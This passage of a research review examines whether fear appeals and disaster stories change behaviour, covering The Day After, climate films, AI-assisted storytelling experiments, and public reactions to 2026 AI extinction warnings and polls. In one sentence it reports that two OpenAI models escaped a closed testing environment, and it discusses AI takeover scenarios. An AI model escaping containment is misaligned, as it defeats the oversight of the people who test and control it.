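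On the other hand, with only six studies, one or two unusual results could change the conclusion. The individual experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues list point in different directions. A 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella fits Witte's model almost perfectly, because a frightening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). But in a 1987 experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, a frightening message increased women's intentions most when it came with no efficacy statement (1.42). That figure comes from a comparison of only 40 women, but the comparisons behind the six-study result have similar weaknesses if they are as small.

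The argument resumed in 2018, when Kok, Peters and others published a paper on "the false belief in fear appeals" and seven groups of researchers replied. Peters and his colleagues wrote afterwards that everyone now agreed that threats have at best small effects on people with low efficacy unless something raises that efficacy. Researchers still disagree about whether those effects are small, zero or harmful. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that official bodies are divided too, with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favouring fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance considering them ineffective.

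Fear appeals usually seem to help a little with ordinary health audiences, but nobody seems to have properly established how they affect people who feel helpless. The finding that fear appeals don't backfire is about group averages, so some people may stop listening even when the group as a whole moves in the intended direction.

### Telling people that they can act

Bigsby and Albarracín tried to separate the two kinds of efficacy. They reviewed 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. Albarracín also worked on the 2015 review, and the two reviews share many studies, so this doesn't independently confirm the earlier result. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works, and 0.18 when they didn't. Information about people's ability to carry out the action made no difference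 (0.29 with it and 0.31 without).

This was a surprise, because both Rogers's theory and Witte's model hold that people need self-efficacy as well. But only one of the 84 papers in the review had varied self-efficacy information separately from response efficacy information. Telling people that something is easy also doesn't always convince them. A 2014 review by Sheeran and colleagues looked at attempts to change how people see a risk, including attempts that didn't use fear appeals. Those that raised only response efficacy did better by 0.38 than those that didn't, across 8 comparisons. Those that raised both kinds of efficacy did better by 0.98, across 7. Albarracín herself advised against relying on fear alone. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that she thought training people in the skills they need would usually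 work better.

Intentions are also a poor substitute for behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to vaccination.

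One possible reason is that fear doesn't lead to a particular action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* cites psychologists who argue that a frightened person might sell shares, check the forecast or run away, and that the fear alone doesn't predict which. It also describes a theory that emotions mainly help people learn from what they have just done. For example, a driver frightened while overtaking on a bend learns not to overtake there. An AI takeover story can frighten readers just as much, but they haven't done anything they could learn to avoid.

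### What carries over to AI

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's review concerned health. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, and those about vaccines, disease or weight averaged 0.52. The effect for environmental and social issues, which are more like AI, was only 0.06, across 11 comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found an effect of 0.24 for a similar category, but they also counted attitudes and didn't adjust for the efficacy information in the messages. Both figures come from too few studies to settle the question, and climate trials that record what people actually do are probably a better guide.

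A vaccine protects the person who gets it, and doctors know roughly how well it works. Readers frightened by *AI 2027* have no comparable way to protect themselves from a takeover. They can write to a politician, give money, join a protest or change career, but the results depend mostly on other people.

Suppose 100,000 letters raise the chance that a legislature passes an AI safety law from 20% to 30%. Each letter then adds one in a million on average, so each writer is almost right to think that their own letter made no difference. A letter could still be well worth writing, because if the law reduced the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million lives in expectation, and one letter's share would be eight lives. But few people find a one-in-a-million chance encouraging, and the calculation assumes that the law would help. Health campaigners can usually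 assume that their advice would help, but people who agree that AI is dangerous often disagree about whether a pause, a treaty or more safety research would reduce the danger.

Efficacy also varies much more between readers than it does for most health advice, such as getting a tetanus jab, which almost anyone can do. Very few people are in a position to refuse to train a dangerous AI system. The same warning might lead an AI researcher to resign or speak out but only worry a nurse, who can do little about the risk.

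That problem came up in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's warning spread on X. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reports that the post had more than 150 million views within about two days. A friend of hers, an arts reporter, asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse", and Forlini found no answer in the post. Coxon proposed no legislation and named no project that anyone could shut down. His main request was that other AI researchers consider calling for different conditions. Other people on social media suggested that the public call their legislators.

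Witte's model supports Forlini's complaint for the general public. The post made the threat seem severe and close, and gave most readers no way to reduce it. But Coxon did suggest something researchers could do, and he showed that leaving was possible by giving up his Anthropic shares. Forlini thinks the lack of detail may even have made it easier for others to speak out, because they would not feel obliged to bring proof. She also suggests that a more specific post might already have led to change, but this is only a guess. In Tannenbaum's review, messages with a single specific target did about as well (0.30) as those with several vague ones, such as eating better and exercising more (0.26).

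Witte's model has a more basic problem with AI. Researchers know that smoking is dangerous, so they can reasonably say that a smoker who rejects the warning is in denial. Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. A reader who calls *AI 2027* far-fetched may be protecting themselves from fear, or may have considered the argument and found it weak, as Marcus did. Both kinds of reader could give the same answers on a questionnaire. Researchers could look for signs of avoidance, such as refusing to read more about AI, but a campaigner who treats all disagreement as denial will never discover that a warning was exaggerated.

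### One scenario with three endings

In a hypothetical experiment, everyone reads the same short AI takeover story, which ends with the death of all humans. One group reads nothing more. A second group also reads "We must all demand safer AI". A third group learns that a committee will vote next month on a bill requiring independent tests of powerful AI systems, and that their own representative is undecided. This group also gets a phone number, a short script and an example of a similar vote that calls from constituents changed.

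The table gives the model's predictions for readers who find the story believable. These are predictions, not findings, since the experiment is imaginary.

| Ending | Likely judgment of efficacy | Prediction from Witte's model |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Low, unless the reader already knows of something useful to do | Mostly fear control: readers avoid the subject or persuade themselves that the story is silly |
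| "We must all demand safer AI" | Low or uncertain, because it's unclear whom to ask, for what, or whether it would help | Mostly fear control, with some action by readers who already know how to campaign |
| Call about a particular bill | Higher, because the call is easy and has some chance of changing a vote | More danger control: more readers call, and fewer dismiss the story |

Readers who find the story unbelievable will probably ignore all three endings, even one with a phone number, because they never get as far as considering what to do.

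The earlier reviews give reasons to expect smaller differences than the table suggests. Fear appeals without efficacy statements still had a positive effect on average, so the story that suggests no action might lead some readers to find one for themselves. If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, the example of calls changing a vote should matter more than the assurance that calling is easy.

A proper test would also need three more groups, each reading a calm account of the same risk with one of the three endings. Otherwise, if the last group made the most calls, the phone number alone might explain the difference. Researchers would have to count actual calls and also ask readers for their probability estimates, since an ending that produces more calls could leave people with a less accurate idea of the risk.

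### When motivation and accuracy conflict

Tannenbaum's group scored a message as successful if people moved in the direction it recommended. This makes sense for vaccination, but it doesn't measure whether people judged the risk accurately. Someone who gets vaccinated because they think they have a 50% chance of catching a rare disease counts as a success.

Their review includes an example of how a message can make a disease seem more or less frightening without saying anything false. In a 1984 experiment by Siero and colleagues, some women read that one woman in fourteen will develop breast cancer. Others read the same figure followed by "You also run that risk!" To make breast cancer seem severe, one version contrasted it with cancer of the uterus, from which 90% to 95% of patients recover. To make it seem manageable, another contrasted it with lung cancer, from which 90% die.

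However, people can become more motivated to act without raising their estimate of the risk. In an experiment with nearly 1,500 participants, *When information security depends on font size* reports that a more prominent and threatening security warning produced more fear and stronger intentions to act than a milder one. The groups did not differ significantly in how vulnerable they thought they were, although the published test statistic suggests that the difference was close to significant. If AI stories have the same effect, some readers may become more willing to act without much change in their p(doom).

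Campaigners are also tempted to exaggerate how much an action will help. A campaigner will get more people to call their representative about a bill by saying that their call could save the world than by saying that it has a one-in-a-million chance of mattering. People who believe the exaggeration may also conclude that the bill would remove most of the danger, and worry less than they should once it passes. But honest claims about efficacy can also encourage action, since someone who learns that legislators count calls from constituents becomes both better informed and more likely to call.

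The conflict should be mildest when the request is small. A three-minute call may be worth making even if the risk is low, so a campaigner can admit to not knowing how large the risk is and still have a good case. Admitting this is much harder for a campaigner who asks someone to give up their career or asks a country to pause AI research, because the size of the risk then matters far more and the campaigner has the most to gain by overstating it.

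## What have stories about climate, nuclear war and other disasters done to audiences?

Films and books about nuclear war and climate change frightened large audiences long before *AI 2027*, and researchers surveyed some of those audiences at the time. These surveys are a better guide to how people respond to a full-length disaster story than experiments that use a paragraph or a headline, although researchers could not randomly assign who in a national audience watched.

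### A nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched, the largest audience yet for a television film, according to Overpeck (2012) in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* Both sides of the argument over nuclear weapons expected the film to change opinion. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze (a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons) organised viewing parties, while conservatives predicted public hysteria. Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group, kept the next day free for distressed viewers.

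The hotlines stayed mostly quiet. One operator in the Washington area had expected panic and thought callers had instead had "a thoughtful reaction".

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed dozens of studies of the film. She found that people thought about nuclear war more after the broadcast and pictured a bleaker aftermath, with fewer survivors, less food, worse medical care and less chance of rebuilding the country. The extra thinking faded after several weeks, and the emotional effect lasted at least a couple of weeks. But the studies repeatedly found no change in people's views on arms control or defence spending, whether researchers questioned them minutes or months later. People did ring an anti-nuclear phone number and contact campaign groups, mainly to ask for information.

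*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) used random national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. It also found that the film did not transform views of nuclear war or weapons. The one surprise was a small patriotic rise in support for President Reagan. Many people had expected the film to damage his nuclear policies. The administration may have contributed to the rise, because Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film and presented it as a reminder of why the United States had a policy of deterrence.

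Viewers could easily fit the film to what they already thought. Overpeck describes a news programme's interviews with two politically active families. The Levys, who favoured deterrence, called the film propaganda, and the Bartons, who favoured a freeze, called it a slap in the face for complacent people. Both families thought the film was against deterrence, but neither could name a scene that supported or contradicted their position. Opinion also had little room to move, since about 77% of Americans already supported a freeze if the Soviet Union joined.

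The many viewers who lost confidence in shelters and hospitals after the film probably judged nuclear war more accurately, even if campaigners might call the film's effect a failure. Officials in the Reagan administration had been telling people that a nuclear war was survivable. One of them, Thomas K. Jones, said that people could save themselves by digging ditches and covering them with doors and dirt. The film contained almost no evidence about how likely a war was, so it was also sensible for viewers to keep their estimate of that the same.

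Researchers disagree about whether *The Day After* changed how probable people thought nuclear war was. Fiske concluded that the film had essentially no effect on this, or on whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent war. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and reported changes in both beliefs. People became less confident that they could make a difference, less hopeful of surviving a war and less keen to survive one. Yet they became more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Fear appeal theory predicts the opposite for people who lose confidence in their ability to help, though it is much easier to get people to intend to act than to get them to act.

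Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the weeks of publicity also affected people, which makes comparisons between viewers and non-viewers hard to interpret. More than half of American adults watched, and the minority who didn't had read about the film and heard friends discuss it. Fiske also notes that viewers had chosen to watch and may have expected the film to upset them. Few of the studies recorded much else about how the two groups differed beforehand.

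*When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) compared 63 students who watched the nuclear war film with 316 who did not. Steyaert predicted that viewers would become less willing to try to stop nuclear war, because the film frightened them without suggesting a remedy. Instead, viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. The general mood was also shifting. According to Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis, Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared.

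Reagan, the film's most powerful viewer, wrote in his memoirs that it "left me greatly depressed". According to Overpeck, it persuaded him that nobody could win a nuclear war. He responded by speeding up research into missile defence, which he had announced eight months before the broadcast, and he still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe. As with Vance and *AI 2027*, a leader clearly took the story seriously, but it is hard to show that it changed his policy.

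Fiske's review also compares two small groups who thought about nuclear war far more than most people. Anti-nuclear activists believed people could prevent a war but not survive one, and wrote to politicians and gave money to campaigns. Survivalists believed people could survive a war but not prevent one, and built shelters and stored food. Both groups had the danger constantly in mind, so what they did must have depended largely on what they thought would work.

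### An ice age at the cinema

The Hollywood disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* opened in May 2004. In the film, global warming shuts down the ocean current that warms the North Atlantic, a giant wave hits Manhattan, and a new ice age covers the northern hemisphere within days. Scientists thought the current could shut down, though they disagreed about how likely that was, but they did not think an ice age could arrive that quickly.

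*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 26% of viewers became more concerned, 12% became less concerned, and 61% gave the same answer both times. But viewers' average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetime fell slightly, from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale.

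People can therefore become more worried about a danger while thinking it less likely. Lowe and colleagues suggest that viewers felt anxious but also recognised the extreme events as science fiction. Viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, although the film is about neither.

A larger study in Germany found the same thing. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) questioned 1,118 cinemagoers in six cities before and after the film, and telephoned 149 of them about four weeks later. Viewers thought climate change less probable after the film but were more willing to act or to call for political action. The researchers think the plot confused people because Germans had learned to expect slow warming with effects far away, and the film showed sudden cold close to home.

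American results looked more encouraging to campaigners. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), by the climate communication researcher Anthony Leiserowitz, drew on two national surveys, one a week before the film opened and one four weeks later. The second included extra people who had seen the film. In a later account, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reported that 83% of viewers said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who had not seen the film. Viewers were also more convinced that climate change was real, even after he adjusted for demographic and political differences.

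The American and European findings don't necessarily conflict. The German and British researchers questioned the same people twice, whereas Leiserowitz compared people who chose to see the film with people who didn't. Even after his adjustments, viewers may have been more interested in the climate to begin with. This may not have mattered much, since only 5% of viewers in Norwich said they had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films, while 74% had come because they liked the trailer. However, the Norwich audience was young, with 46% under 30, and was very concerned before the film started.

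About 10% of Americans saw the film, so even if it caused the whole 11-point difference in concern, the share of concerned people in the country would have risen by only about one percentage point. Leiserowitz still concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale". The film may have mattered more by getting people to look for information. Leiserowitz and a colleague found that traffic to climate websites was higher from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it. Some organisations launched their sites on opening day and so missed the first 10 days of increased interest.

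The film left some viewers with a worse understanding of climate science. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) describes a Cambridge survey in which people who had seen it were more willing to spend money on limiting climate change but less likely to understand the science correctly. In Leiserowitz's study, viewers were more likely than other people to expect more intense weather, as scientists did, but also more likely to believe that global warming could cause a new ice age.

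Lowe and colleagues invited viewers back a month later, and 11 came. Several said that they had soon become absorbed in everyday life and worried less, though at least one reported recycling more. Another viewer complained of not knowing "exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and said that the film would have had more impact otherwise. *AI 2027* handles this better than a film can, because readers can use its footnotes and its warning about the years after 2026 to see which parts have more evidence behind them. Someone who only watches a video of the story may have much the same trouble separating fact from fiction as the cinemagoers in Norwich. If they find the ending absurd, they may come to think that all AI risk is less likely, including the parts that don't depend on the ending.

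### Does alarm about the climate backfire?

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether to frighten people. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole argued against it in *"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), which reported two small British studies of how people respond to images of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention and made the problem seem important, but tended to leave people feeling they could do nothing about it. Images connected with everyday life engaged people better. The method was good for finding out how images made people feel, but the studies didn't follow participants to see what they did.

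Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer made a stronger claim in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), that dire messages can make people doubt the danger itself. They thought this would happen mainly to people who believe that the world is just and that people get what they deserve. A future in which innocent children suffer contradicts that belief, and one way to protect it is to deny that such a future is coming. In their first experiment, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending. In the second experiment, they strengthened or weakened this belief in 45 people before showing them frightening videos. The participants whose belief had been strengthened became more sceptical.

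Campaigners cited the result widely, but it comes from fewer than 150 people and applies to a particular kind of person. Also, only one of the two endings offered a solution, so the students may have been reacting to the lack of a remedy and not to the fear.

The argument reached a much larger public in July 2017, when *New York* magazine published David Wallace-Wells's article *The Uninhabitable Earth*. It described the lethal heat, famine and economic collapse that could come by the end of the century if the world did little to cut emissions. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected that it overstated some dangers, such as a sudden release of methane from thawing permafrost. He also argued that doom could paralyse people as effectively as denial. Wallace-Wells replied that he was describing a worst case, not making a prediction, and that far more people were complacent about the climate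 than despairing.

Mann's two objections need different evidence. Physicists can check whether the methane claim is right without knowing how any reader reacted, and an accurate article could still paralyse its readers. Wallace-Wells's defence is also incomplete, because people who read a truthful account of the worst case will overestimate the danger if they take it as the likely outcome. He needed to say how probable the worst case was as clearly as he said how terrible it would be. *AI 2027* needs to do the same, which is harder because climate scientists have models of the atmosphere and nobody has a comparable model of an AI takeover.

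The largest test of dire climate messages so far did not completely support either side. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One described the effects of climate change in a doom-and-gloom style meant to cause negative emotions. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious number task that earned real trees for a planting charity.

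| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making climate change feel closer | Up 2.3% |
| Policy support | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | Up 2.6% |
| Sharing information | Negative emotions | Up 12.1% |
| Tree planting | None | No increase, and some interventions reduced it |

The gloomy message was the best at getting people to share something on social media, which takes one click, but it was among the messages that reduced tree planting, which took several minutes of dull work. The effects were mostly limited to people who weren't already sceptical about climate change. The trial didn't repeat Feinberg and Willer's test of belief in a just world, so it doesn't show whether they were right about people who hold that belief.

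Vlasceanu and her colleagues could reasonably treat stronger belief in climate change as an improvement, because the evidence that humans are warming the planet is overwhelming. There is no comparable evidence for how high someone's p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, should be, so researchers can't assume that a story that raises it has made people's judgment more accurate.

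### Letters from 2050

The intervention that raised belief most in the trial targeted psychological distance, which is how remote an event feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. The evidence is inconsistent on whether people neglect climate change because it feels remote and would act if it felt closer, as many campaigners assume. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) cites one review in which people who felt closer to the problem generally did more about it, though some studies found no relationship or the reverse. Another review argued that most people already see climate change as real and immediate.

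Their own experiment tested whether AI could make the future feel closer by writing letters from people living in it. Parents in the United States read about two versions of 2050, one in which countries did little about climate change and one in which they did a lot. A control group read both as a neutral policy report. A second group read them as letters from an imaginary person in 2050. A third group gave their child's name, age, gender and location, and the AI wrote the letters as if from that child as an adult. All three formats drew on the same climate simulator.

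The main analysis covered the 1,654 parents who read about both futures. Compared with the report, the letters made them feel considerably more empathy for people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. Support for a package of climate policies didn't detectably change. It was 0.01 points lower on a seven-point scale after the stranger's letters and 0.05 lower after the child's. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who donated it was 3 percentage points higher after the stranger's letters and 4 points higher after the child's, but either difference could easily be due to chance. The results are also compatible with a rise of 9 or 10 points, so the letters may have had a modest effect on donations that the experiment was too small to confirm.

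A letter from a parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger. Parents who read either letter found the future no more vivid, and reported no more fear or motivation, than parents who read the report, though the letters do seem to have produced sympathy.

The letters also made the good future seem less likely. Parents rated its likelihood 0.42 points lower after the stranger's letters and 0.30 lower after the child's, again on a seven-point scale, while the bad future seemed about as likely as before. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that showing people several contrasting outcomes may make the good one seem less achievable. But the control group had read about the same two outcomes, so the contrast alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps a good future looks like the result of a plan when people read about it in a policy report, but like wishful thinking when they read about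 it in a cheerful letter. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The comparison also calls for caution because it was no longer fully random after the researchers excluded everyone who didn't read both futures, as they had said they would. Of 2,422 usable participants, 659 remained in the report group, 515 in the stranger group and 480 in the child group. If the groups were about the same size at the start, roughly 82% of those given the report stayed in the analysis, compared with 64% and 59% of those given letters. The parents who finished the letters may have been more patient or more interested in the climate than those who gave up.

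If the drop in hope is real, a scenario with a good and a bad ending, such as *AI 2027*, could leave readers with stronger feelings about both but less belief that the good one could happen. That would discourage them from working towards it.

### Writing oneself into the disaster

In the 63-country trial, people supported climate policies more after writing a letter to the future, whereas the American parents only read letters that an AI had written. This fits the older experiments on imagination, in which people changed their expectations by working out for themselves how something could happen. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants and an AI share the writing. The AI writes the opening of a story about the participant's own life, and the participant continues it. Whenever the participant pauses, the AI suggests the next few words, which they can accept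 or ignore.

The first experiment had 1,007 American participants. One group used the system for about six minutes to write about having to wait 14 months for a specialist doctor because the government had cut grants for medical training. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. A third used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but concerned a cyberattack on satellites. Its expert-written story came from a NATO workshop. The table shows the advantage of the personal stories in standard deviations.

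| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but compared with reading the expert-written story, writing about the risk shifted attitudes over three times as far on satellites as on science funding. The average person who wrote about a satellite attack supported protection more strongly than about 71% of those who read the NATO story, compared with 56% for science funding.

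The expert-written stories changed people's attitudes about policy surprisingly little. Subtracting one comparison from the other suggests that they made the risks feel closer than unrelated writing did, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. But they shifted attitudes by only about 0.1 standard deviations on satellites and not at all on science funding.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think attitudes to satellite security changed more than attitudes to science funding because few people had a settled opinion about satellites. News organisations had covered science funding about 30 times as much in the previous two years. Political ideology was a weak predictor of both attitudes, but it explained about six times as much of the variation in those to science funding. Participants in the science experiment also mentioned their existing views more often when they commented on the task. Those who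 said they knew little about science funding moved by 0.32 compared with readers of the expert-written story, while the others hardly moved. This pattern was weaker in the satellite experiment, where better-informed people changed their attitudes too.

The satellite story may also have taught people how much they rely on satellites. Many wrote afterwards that they had never realised how much of their day depended on them, and they mentioned card payments especially often. People who discover that they really do rely on satellites have a good reason to care more about protecting them. An imaginary delay in seeing a doctor is less informative, because a sceptic would question whether cuts to training grants would cause such a delay.

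The questionnaires could explain part of the gap. The science experiment measured attitudes with two questions, one of which asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and a story about future cuts has little bearing on that. The satellite experiment had seven questions, including whether people would vote against a politician who proposed cutting protection. The expert-written stories also differed, since one was about a medical success and the other about a disaster. Ashkinaze and colleagues found little evidence that such differences explain the gap, but they didn't vary how settled people's views were, so their own explanation is only the most likely of several.

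Detail helped some participants and put others off. The 14-month wait was among the details participants most often praised and most often complained about. In the satellite experiment, participants complained most about implausibility, and one found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so absorbed in their own troubles that they lost sight of the policy. The AI also invented personal facts, and in one case suggested a phone call to an aunt who had died.

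Neither experiment measured whether participants' estimates of the probability of a satellite attack or a funding cut became more accurate. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to make an invented danger feel personal. They think the risk is smaller than with ready-made propaganda, because people write much of the story themselves and know the topic in advance. They may be underestimating it, since people tend to trust conclusions they believe they reached on their own, and whoever runs the system still chooses the disaster. Participants also gave all their answers immediately after the task, so the effects may fade, as the extra attention to nuclear war did within weeks of *The Day After*.

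### Can a story work without a remembered disaster?

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the effect of *The Day After* to living memories of the Second World War, and add that by 1983 everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. People who remembered the war had also built the earlier movement against nuclear weapons, in the 1950s and 1960s. On this view, audiences have no experience they can connect to a story about an AI takeover.

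Memories of war may well have helped the early movement, but they explain less about *The Day After*. Most of its American viewers had never been near a bombed city. Fiske found that Americans typically described nuclear war abstractly, as total ruin, and mentioned buildings more than people, while Hiroshima survivors spoke almost entirely about human suffering. The film gave viewers images that most of them lacked, but it didn't change their views on policy. If memories of war determined whether a story moves the public, *The Day After* should have done better.

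The satellite experiment is a more direct problem for the argument, because hardly anyone remembers a large attack on satellites, yet attitudes moved most there. But participants knew what it was like to pay by card or follow a map on a phone, and had only to imagine these things failing. Writers of AI scenarios can draw on familiar experience in the same way early in a story, when software takes over a reader's workplace or a government department that nobody can reach by phone. This is harder towards the end of the story, because people have no everyday experience of extinction and can't imagine coping with its aftermath.

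AI takeover is like satellite security because most people have never thought through how it might happen, and the newcomers in Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience changed their estimates the most. AI in general is more like science funding, because people hear about it constantly and many have opinions about the companies and their products. A personal story might therefore change someone's mind more about a narrow question they had never considered, such as whether companies should be able to shut down a system that controls a power grid, than about whether AI is good or bad.

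Nuclear war and satellite attacks also differ from AI takeover in what people dispute. Nobody doubted in 1983 that nuclear missiles would destroy a city if launched, so a film that made the destruction feel real left open only whether anyone would launch them. With AI, people disagree about whether a system would ever try to take control and whether it could succeed. Someone who spent six minutes writing about their own last day under a hostile AI might well come to support stricter regulation, but they would have assumed from the start that the AI would try and could succeed.

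## What followed when AI extinction warnings reached a mass audience?

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which warned that AI could kill everyone, drew more than 100 million views on X, close to the television audience for *The Day After*. Unlike the film, the post stated the danger without describing how the catastrophe would unfold. The episode therefore shows how a large public reacted to the conclusion that vivid scenarios reach, but not how a vivid scenario affects people.

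### From resignation letters to a national argument

Other insiders had resigned with public warnings before Coxon. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports that it drew about 1 million views in 48 hours, while The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reports more than 7 million.

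In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. On 7 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

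Coxon resigned the next day. He had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes two senior colleagues who backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead, said more senior employees tended to be more worried.

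PBS reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, but view counts on X can overstate the number of people reached because the same user can be counted more than once. A view also requires only that the post appear on a screen, which can involve much less attention than spending an evening watching *The Day After*.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how Hubinger's figure made the warning far more alarming. Inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can express great uncertainty about something that has never happened, but people outside heard a safety warning. Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about how much risk people will tolerate, but less fair about the evidence, because engineers can estimate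 the chance of a crash from millions of flights, while Hubinger's number is a personal judgment.

Many people rejected the warning. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that a senior Pentagon official was among them. Some critics called Hubinger's post calculated "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

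### What changed in the polls

Several polls of Americans over the next three weeks produced high headline figures for concern about AI. The research company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

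In spring, by contrast, only 45% had told the polling company YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. That is 28 points lower than Quinnipiac's figure, but the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Quinnipiac asked about something that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to be concerned about. The answer options also differed. In YouGov's poll, 18% said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding both groups, the figures are 54% and 74%, which reduces the gap to 20 points without accounting for the difference in wording.

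Alarming headlines about public opinion also predate Coxon. Android Central covered an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults under a headline saying that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A person can consistently believe both, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still help someone start a nuclear war. But many of these respondents can't have had a superintelligent takeover in mind.

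Polls that repeat a question word for word are better evidence of change. YouGov put its question about the end of the human race to a very large sample in 2023, then asked it again that November (YouGov, 2023) and in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

| Date | US adults | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
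| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Almost nothing changed in the period that included *AI 2027*, its film adaptation, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Sharma's resignation. These warnings had no noticeable effect on the country as a whole, though they may have affected the people who read or watched them.

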